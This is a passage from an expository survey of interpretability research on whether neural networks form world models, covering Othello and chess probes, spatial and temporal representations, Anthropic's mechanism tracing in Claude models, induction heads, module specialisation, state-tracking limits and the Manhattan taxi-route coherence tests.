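The linear representation also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. This gave 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02 errors per position, so the network used all three directions.

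A probe can only find a variable that someone has thought to label. The linear probe failed with black and white labels, but that did not show that the network had no simple code for the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". It is especially serious outside games, where there is often no complete list of candidate variables and a reasonable human description may not be the one that makes the network's computation simple.

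Nanda and colleagues also found that the board representation doesn't account for all of the network's behaviour. If the network always worked out the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From around move 30, the correct moves often appeared first. Few empty squares remain late in the game and more of them are legal, so cruder cues may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in this half of the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the representation is real. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms for finding legal moves. Whether the network as a whole has a coherent model of Othello is a separate question.

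In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples, and finding strongly similar board features across models. These results make it unlikely that the original Othello finding was a quirk of one small network, but they don't show whether the models use the board information.

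### Chess, and the strength of the players

Random games are unusually favourable data because they cover the possible positions so widely. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games between human players, and even the nonlinear probes got more than 9% of squares wrong on that network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the problem was too little data. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The transformers read the moves one character at a time, so they also had to learn what a move was.

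The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish in 64% of games. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had left the training data by the tenth turn. A linear probe with the "mine" and "yours" labels identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for an untrained network. (The second figure is high because so many squares are empty.)

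To test whether the network used its internal board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the move record unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The network clearly used its internal board, but the edit was imprecise, since erasing one pawn also made the other pawns harder to read.

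Human games have another hidden variable, the players' skill. Skill affects which legal move comes next, so a network that estimates it can predict moves better. A probe on the trained network distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69% on an untrained network.

To test whether this estimate of skill affected play, Karvonen subtracted the network's average activations over 2,000 weak games from its average over 2,000 strong ones, then added the difference to its activations as it played. In games from the usual starting position, its win rate against Stockfish rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but in games that began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The network had been trained to continue games as their players would, whether or not that led to a win. Karvonen suggests that random openings resemble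 weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves.

This gives some support to Sutskever's argument that predicting human data requires learning about the people behind it. The network inferred the players' skill, which isn't recorded in any move, and changing the inferred value changed how well the network played. But a single scale from weak to strong is much simpler than a model of someone's thoughts.

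### Maps and timelines in language models

Ordinary text has no board position to compare with the activations, so Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used where places are and when things happened as variables with known values. They passed tens of thousands of names through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on the activations for some names and tested them on others. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights.

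| Names | Number | Variable | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 |

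Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. However, Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a map. The model's activations might record only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn from its training labels where each country lies and put every French town at the centre of France, so the geography would come from the probe rather than the model.

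To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, the error was the share of places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so chance would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error in the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial code, since the model could also store larger regions that cross borders.

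Most of this evidence shows only that the information can be read from the network. In the clearest intervention, Gurnee and Tegmark used a neuron they had found in the 7-billion-weight model, whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", and fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for each of the works they tried. The model therefore uses at least one signal about dates, but this doesn't show that it uses the full map or timeline that the probes recovered.

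### Is the map only word co-occurrence?

Texts about Lyon and Marseille share words that don't appear in texts about Osaka. A model that only recorded which words tend to appear together would therefore give nearby places similar activations, and a probe could turn this similarity into coordinates.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, quantified this objection. He repeated the probing on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released, but replaced the language model with static word vectors. A static vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that a given word appears near, and it stays the same in every sentence. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors. These vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

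Llama-2 still did much better on places, with 0.88 to 0.91. Barenholtz found that its advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly. He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which avoid the problem of shared names because each article is about one particular place or person. These vectors matched Pythia, a smaller language model, on coordinates, and the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 on year of death. That comparison covered only the 89% of places and 63% of people with such vectors. The vectors also had an advantage because each was already tied to the right Paris or Henry, while the language model had to infer which one a name referred to.

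The objection holds against the claim that a good probe score reveals more than word associations. Under the definition Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, it casts doubt on whether the map is *learned*. It is weaker against the Othello and chess results, which rest on successful edits as well as probes. It doesn't apply to the time neuron, and Barenholtz says his comparison doesn't cover interventions.

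But word statistics can carry this much geography only if something gives them their structure. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how this happens. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. Common methods for static word vectors approximately capture the largest patterns in the matrix

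M_ij ≈ log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)],

which is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict. For the names of months, the entries depend almost entirely on how far apart the months are. March and April have about the same value as August and September. Each row of the 12 by 12 matrix is therefore the row above it, shifted by one place.

The principal patterns (eigenvectors) of any such matrix are waves. The strongest pair here completes one cycle per year and gives month n the coordinates

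(cos 2πn/12, sin 2πn/12),

which is a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. Years and places don't wrap around as months do, but their patterns are also waves, and a linear probe can add several waves together to approximate a date or a coordinate. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, and derives the circle of fifths from the way musical chords occur together.

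Co-occurrence carries more information than the phrase "only co-occurrence" suggests. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. This removed the direct evidence of which months are close, but the months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate size. Many other words vary with the season, so the seasonal words that appear near each month are enough to put the months in order. They prove that the structure is robust in this way when a continuous hidden variable, here the time of year, governs the statistics of many words at once.

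A representation can come from word co-occurrence and still track a fact about the world, because the world affects which words appear together. But finding the map of places in a model does not show that the model uses it to compute anything. To show that, researchers have to follow a variable from the input to the output.

### Tracing mechanisms in a production model

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has done some of the most detailed work of this kind. Its researchers train a second network to break activations down into features, which are directions in activation space. Only a few features are active on any given input. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows estimates of how strongly each feature excites or inhibits others on one prompt. The graph is a hypothesis about the computation, which they can test with interventions.

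In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a released chatbot model. One prompt asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". The model had therefore represented a word several tokens before writing it, and used that representation to choose the words in between.

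The same researchers found that the model computed 36 + 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimated the answer's approximate size, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. Intervening on the last-digit features changed the answer as this account predicts. When asked how it got the result, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the pathways in the graph.

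### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

The most complete account is of how a model predicts line breaks. Many documents in the training data, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where the lines break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, but it receives tokens, which don't include their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

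In the main example, the limit is 50 characters per line, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

**Counting the characters.** The vector for each token contains information about the token's length. In the first layer, several attention heads attend to the last line break. Each estimates the number of characters since that break by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. The heads cover different ranges. Five of them together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

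**Storing the count on a curve.** The model stores the count along a curve, even though a linear probe can read it from the activations with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve that fits almost entirely within six dimensions. As in the Othello work, the form of the probe assumed a straight line. This time the probe succeeded, but its success didn't show that the model stores the count that way.

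Placing 150 distinguishable values on a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between values. Giving each value its own direction would take up 150 dimensions. As a compromise, the curve bends through a few dimensions, which can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. Its ripples have much the same mathematical origin as those in the circle of months, because in both cases the similarity between two vectors depends on how far apart the counts or months are, and only the strongest waves fit into the available dimensions.

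**Comparing the count with the limit.** At each line break the model also stores the width of the line that has just ended, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two. Simplified to two dimensions, the count i is a point at angle ωi on a circle and the line width k is a point at angle ωk. The head's query and key matrices turn one circle relative to the other by a fixed offset ε, so the attention score between the two points is proportional to

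cos[ω(k − i − ε)].

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the counts lay on a straight line, the same operation would only multiply i by k, and the product would not peak near the end of the line of text. In the model's activations, the vectors for a count and a matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count.

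A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. The model has several with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range.

In its late layers, the network represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the aluminum example, features for the planned word and for the approaching line limit both feed into a feature that makes a line break more probable and "aluminum" less probable.

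Experiments show that the model uses these variables. Deleting the six dimensions that represent the character count raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line, and so did editing its representation of the number of characters remaining.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in records of changes to computer code, where it marks where to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads shifted their attention away from the line break, which disrupted the prediction even though the insertion did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly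 looked like code or delimiters.

Parts of the mechanism remain unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width and how it handles words of more than one token. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after it learned to predict text, but the skill doesn't seem to require it, since even very small models trained only to predict text can do the task. To do it, they have to infer the width of the page, which depends on how somebody laid out the document and may have nothing to do with its subject.

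## How does a network of identical parts come to do different jobs in different places?

Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads that count characters and others that compare the count with the line's width, though no engineer assigned any head its job. Within a layer, all attention heads have the same design, and so do all feed-forward units (or neurons), which each compute one activation. At the start of training, they differ only in their weights, which engineers set at random.

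### How training separates identical units

The random start is essential, as a very small network can show. It has two units and must carry two signals, A and B, to two separate outputs. Each unit has one weight for A and one for B, and uses them both to read the inputs and to drive the outputs. If the rows of a matrix U hold the two units' weights, an input x gives the output UᵀUx. The network does its job perfectly when UᵀU equals I, the matrix that leaves every input unchanged. Gradient descent on the squared error changes U by a small multiple of

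U(I − UᵀU).

If both units start with the weights (0.15, 0.15), they get the same update at every step and remain identical. Training stops when both reach (0.5, 0.5), where the network sends half of each signal to each output. The network can't do better because two identical units can do no more than one.

One unit now starts at (0.2, 0.1) and the other at (0.1, 0.2). The first unit's weight for A is larger, so it affects the output more and grows faster. Its weight for B also grows at first, to about 0.2, but this mixes the two signals, and the resulting error pushes the weight back towards zero. Training ends with the weights at (1, 0) and (0, 1), one unit for each signal.

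With other starting weights, each unit can end up carrying part of both signals. For example, units that start at (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2) end at about (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), and the network still carries both signals perfectly. Random differences therefore explain why units come to differ, but not why they would divide the work into categories that people recognise, such as grammar and arithmetic.

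*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neurons specialise because this reduces interference. If the same neurons serve two kinds of computation, the signals can disrupt each other when a text requires both at once. Training can also damage one skill while improving the other, because both depend on the same weights. Separate neurons avoid both problems. The paper's experiments don't test this hypothesis directly, but it fits some earlier results that the paper cites. Recurrent networks that Yang and colleagues trained on 20 cognitive tasks in 2019 developed groups of units that specialised in particular tasks. Image networks that Dobs and colleagues trained in 2022 to recognise both faces and objects split into two subnetworks, one for each. In both cases, however, the researchers chose the tasks and trained the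 networks on them directly, whereas a network that only learns to predict text isn't given a list of separate tasks.

### Induction heads

The best-understood specialised part of a transformer trained on text is the induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more probable when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works together with a head in an earlier layer. Take the text "Vera Ruiz met Vera", with each word as one token:

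1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at "Ruiz" now also records that "Vera" came before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Vera" computes a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Vera". The key at "Ruiz" matches.
3. The head copies information from that position, which raises the score of "Ruiz" as the next token.

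The same steps work for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common word pairs doesn't help.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how well they used context by how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, in both large and small models. Induction heads, which predict that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text, formed during the same period. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" on its later appearances, but worse at predicting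 the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Models might have learned to combine layers at that point, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. A one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because no earlier layer has told the position "Ruiz" what came before it, and one-layer models never showed the jump. The researchers then let each head mix the key at position j with the previous one,

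k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1},

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This supplies the missing information within a single layer. One-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper ones showed it earlier than before.

In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of later context. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, so their evidence that induction heads also account for most use of context there is mainly correlational.

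### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

Induction heads do a narrow job. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) looks for broader divisions of labor with a method neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. The researchers gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences.

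They then ablated (switched off) the top 1% of these units. Five models that had completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" now produced gibberish or near-gibberish. When they ablated the same number of random units instead, four of the five models still gave the original ending, and the other wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb". Across ten models, ablating as little as 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on grammar and language tests, while ablating random units had very little effect.

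But random units are a weak control. Units that respond strongly to sentences might matter for everything a model does, in which case ablating them would ruin its arithmetic too. AlKhamissi and colleagues also had much less success when they used the method to find units for reasoning and social inference. Ablating the selected units did more damage than ablating random ones in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for social inference.

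Han and colleagues used a stricter test. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how strongly they responded. For each of 46 tasks they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and gave each neuron the score

(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the neuron's activation affects the preference for the right answer. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompt, and tested the model on every other task. The table shows the average results for six models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

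| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The damage is mostly domain-specific, though less so for physical and social reasoning. "Modular" may still be too strong, because the top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The groups also aren't clearly separated by location, since neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

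Han and colleagues tested whether the groups just reflect vocabulary, since physics problems mention objects and materials, and social ones mention feelings. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from each other.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano controlled the wording more directly in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026). Five smaller models used much the same connections to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" whether the problem was written in digits or in words. They used different connections to spell out the expression without calculating it, even though the input was the same. The arithmetic connections also overlapped little with those for grammar. Vocabulary is therefore an unlikely explanation,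 at least for the split between language and arithmetic.

Language processing seems to divide further along grammatical lines. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) reports that, in seven models, subject-verb agreement and determiner-noun agreement ("these men", "this man") depend on overlapping units.

Han and colleagues used models further trained to follow instructions, so next-token prediction may not explain all of this. However, they cite earlier work in which such training left the underlying circuits largely unchanged.

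### A shared workspace

A network's specialised parts have to exchange results to solve problems that involve several of them. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of human consciousness, the brain contains many specialised processors that mostly work separately. In this account, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared store that many of the processors can read.

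Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over positions t, later or equal positions t′, and 1,000 prompts. This matrix estimates how a small change to the residual stream in layer ℓ usually affects the final vectors at that position and afterwards. Combined with the model's output matrix, it gives each vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to mention spiders at some point, though not necessarily now. The researchers call the set of activations that one can build from a few such directions, typically no more than 25, the J-space.

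One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Changing any representation of spiders might have the same effect, so the researchers tested whether these directions are special. They found the vector for each unspoken concept by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, although that part typically made up only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder succeeded 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also stopped it from altering the J-space in later layers.

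Many other computations don't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also uses a character count to decide where to break lines. Changing that count in the J-space changed the model's answer about the line's length, but didn't change where it broke the line.

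The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position over a range of layers. When the range was widest, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about spiders fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and judged grammar about as well as before.

In this limited sense, the model has both routine processing and a shared format for flexible reasoning. The comparison with the brain is looser, because the study found no clearly separate modules outside the J-space, and information moves forward through the layers rather than around a loop. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also selects directions by their effect on the model's words, which guarantees some connection with verbal report. The results on unspoken reasoning are stronger evidence because the method doesn't guarantee them.

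### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Because the layers don't loop, each step that depends on an earlier one has to happen in a later layer, and a transformer has the same number of layers however many steps a problem needs. To answer the spider question, the model must identify the animal in one layer before a later layer can look up how many legs it has. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass. The intermediate result 21 became the leading J-space token about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8% later, and the answer, 49, came only in the final layers.

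Computer scientists study this limit with problems in which a state changes repeatedly. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 5. Working from left to right gives

ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → BCAED → DCAEB.

Applying four swaps one at a time takes four steps, because each step needs the result of the one before. A network can use fewer layers by first combining the swaps in pairs, which it can do without knowing the order of the objects. The first two swaps turn any order VWXYZ into WXVYZ, and the last two turn any order VWXYZ into YWXZV. A network can work out both rules in one round, then combine them in a second to turn ABCDE into DCAEB. Eight swaps need three rounds and 1,024 need ten, because each round doubles the number of swaps that one rule covers.

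The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but only logarithmically. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of constant-depth circuits can. Such circuits probably cannot track five objects through lists of arbitrary length. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

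Rearrangements of three objects are easier to track, because each one is a rotation, a swap, or a combination of the two. A network can first work out whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, then count rotations, reversing the direction of the count after an odd number of swaps. Each count takes a constant number of layers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if the updates to each part of a state depend on the parts before it, and separate blocks of layers can track each part, then a stack of those blocks can track the whole state. Five is the smallest number of objects whose rearrangements can't be broken down into simple counts in this way.

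### How trained models track swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after every step in sequences of 100 rearrangements. To find out which method a model had learned, they changed the first rearrangement and ran the model on the altered sequence. They then restored the original activations in one layer for the first few positions and checked whether the original answer returned. The number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with the layer's depth, as expected if the model combines rearrangements in larger and larger groups. They found no evidence that models simulated the sequence one step at a time.

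Some models used grouping alone. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used grouping to choose among the rest. These models had early attention heads that attended to the rearrangements with an odd number of swaps. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on sequences up to about the length they were trained on, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. The models that used only grouping generally stayed accurate up to greater lengths.

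The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned pure grouping if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the odd-or-even shortcut if they started from random weights. Small early differences can therefore affect a network's overall algorithm as well as the job each unit does. Li and colleagues do not establish whether language models use the same methods to follow the events in a story.

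### Writing out the steps

A language model can carry out a longer chain of steps than one pass allows by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the early layers can use what the late layers computed. In the example with five objects, the model could write BACDE after the first swap, then BCADE, and so on. Each pass then applies only one swap to the last order written, which takes the same number of layers however many swaps there are. With L layers and n written tokens, a chain of dependent computations can be about nL layers long instead of L.

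The Anthropic study found some evidence that models use written steps in this way. Removing the leading J-space directions harmed Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. A model that must give the final order immediately after reading the last swap has nowhere to write such results, so the limit on depth applies in full.

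## Does accurate prediction show that a network has a coherent model of the world?

A network can lack a coherent model of its subject even if it predicts its data almost perfectly and researchers can read the hidden variables behind the data from its activations. Several of the networks described so far meet both conditions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks that also met them, but the directions these networks gave don't fit any possible street map.

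### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and used records of taxi rides to generate routes through it. They wrote each route as a sequence of tokens giving the start, the destination, and then a list of compass directions. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token. One training set contained only shortest routes, another contained routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

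The networks produced valid routes 96 to 99% of the time for pairs of start and destination not in the training data. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. Almost every turn the networks ranked first was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the map implied by these directions, adding a false street only when no real one fit the route. The map they reconstructed from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

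The researchers also replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, like detours around roadworks. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of its routes with half of its turns replaced.

A detour takes the driver off the shortest route, into a situation absent from the first network's training data. Random walks include such situations. But the random-walk network was also much larger and was trained on about 40 times as many tokens, so the variety of its routes may not be the only reason it handled detours better.

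### Same state, same future

Checking whether the next move is legal is a weak test, because very different situations can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that contains no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

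The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, suggests a better test. It applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and it leads to two requirements:

- **Compression:** two sequences that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations.
- **Distinction:** two sequences that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only after many steps.

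Causal states are the groups of pasts that a perfect predictor must distinguish. They follow the same logic, except that pasts are grouped by the probabilities of their continuations, not just by which continuations are possible.

In the taxi data, a state is the current intersection together with the destination. To test compression, the researchers took two routes to the same state and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. They counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. To test distinction, they took routes to two different states, worked out which continuations are possible from the first state but not the second, and measured how many of these the network also allowed only from the first.

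| Training routes | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinctions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguishes different states, but half the time what it allows next depends on how the driver reached the intersection. A probe for the intersection can't detect this problem, because the activations may contain the right intersection along with irrelevant details of the route, and the rest of the network may respond to both.

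The low scores may overstate how incoherent the networks' models are. A network trained only on shortest routes should give legal but longer routes a low probability, so even a perfect predictor of its data would miss some of the distinctions. That doesn't explain its low compression score, because the shortest way to a destination from a given intersection doesn't depend on how the driver got there. But the compression test is strict, since a single stray continuation makes a pair of routes fail. The random-walk network failed it half the time and still handled detours well.

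The same tests gave opposite results for two Othello networks from Li, Hopkins and colleagues' original study. The one trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and its play broke down as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The one trained on random legal games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly whatever moves they forced on it. So training a network to predict the next token can produce coherent outputs, at least when the data cover a wide range of possible situations.

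### A test based on learning something new

These tests concern the task a network was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples. Many rules fit a few examples equally well, so the rule a learner settles on reveals its inductive bias. If the network organises its inputs by the state of the world, it should favour rules that depend only on that state.

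Their inductive bias probe works as follows when there is a finite number of states. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further, on 100 labelled sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They then repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compute two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

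distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

In this made-up example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line and moves left (L) or right (R). The table gives the predictions of three networks in four rounds of fine-tuning.

| Moves | Final position | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| RRL | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
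| RR | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| RRRL | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| **Respecting state** | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Distinguishing state** | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Network A generalises by position. Its second score is 0.5, the best one can expect, because two positions get the same random label half the time. Network B generalises by the last move, so it separates sequences that end at the same position and groups together some that end at different positions. Network C gives every sequence the same label, so its first score is perfect and its second is zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

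### Orbits without a law of gravity

For states that vary continuously, the researchers used a general version of the probe, and their main example was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with this law and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. It did so very accurately. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

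Under Newton's laws, masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine the rest of an orbit. The researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of these quantities and compared it with an oracle, a predictor given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar states.

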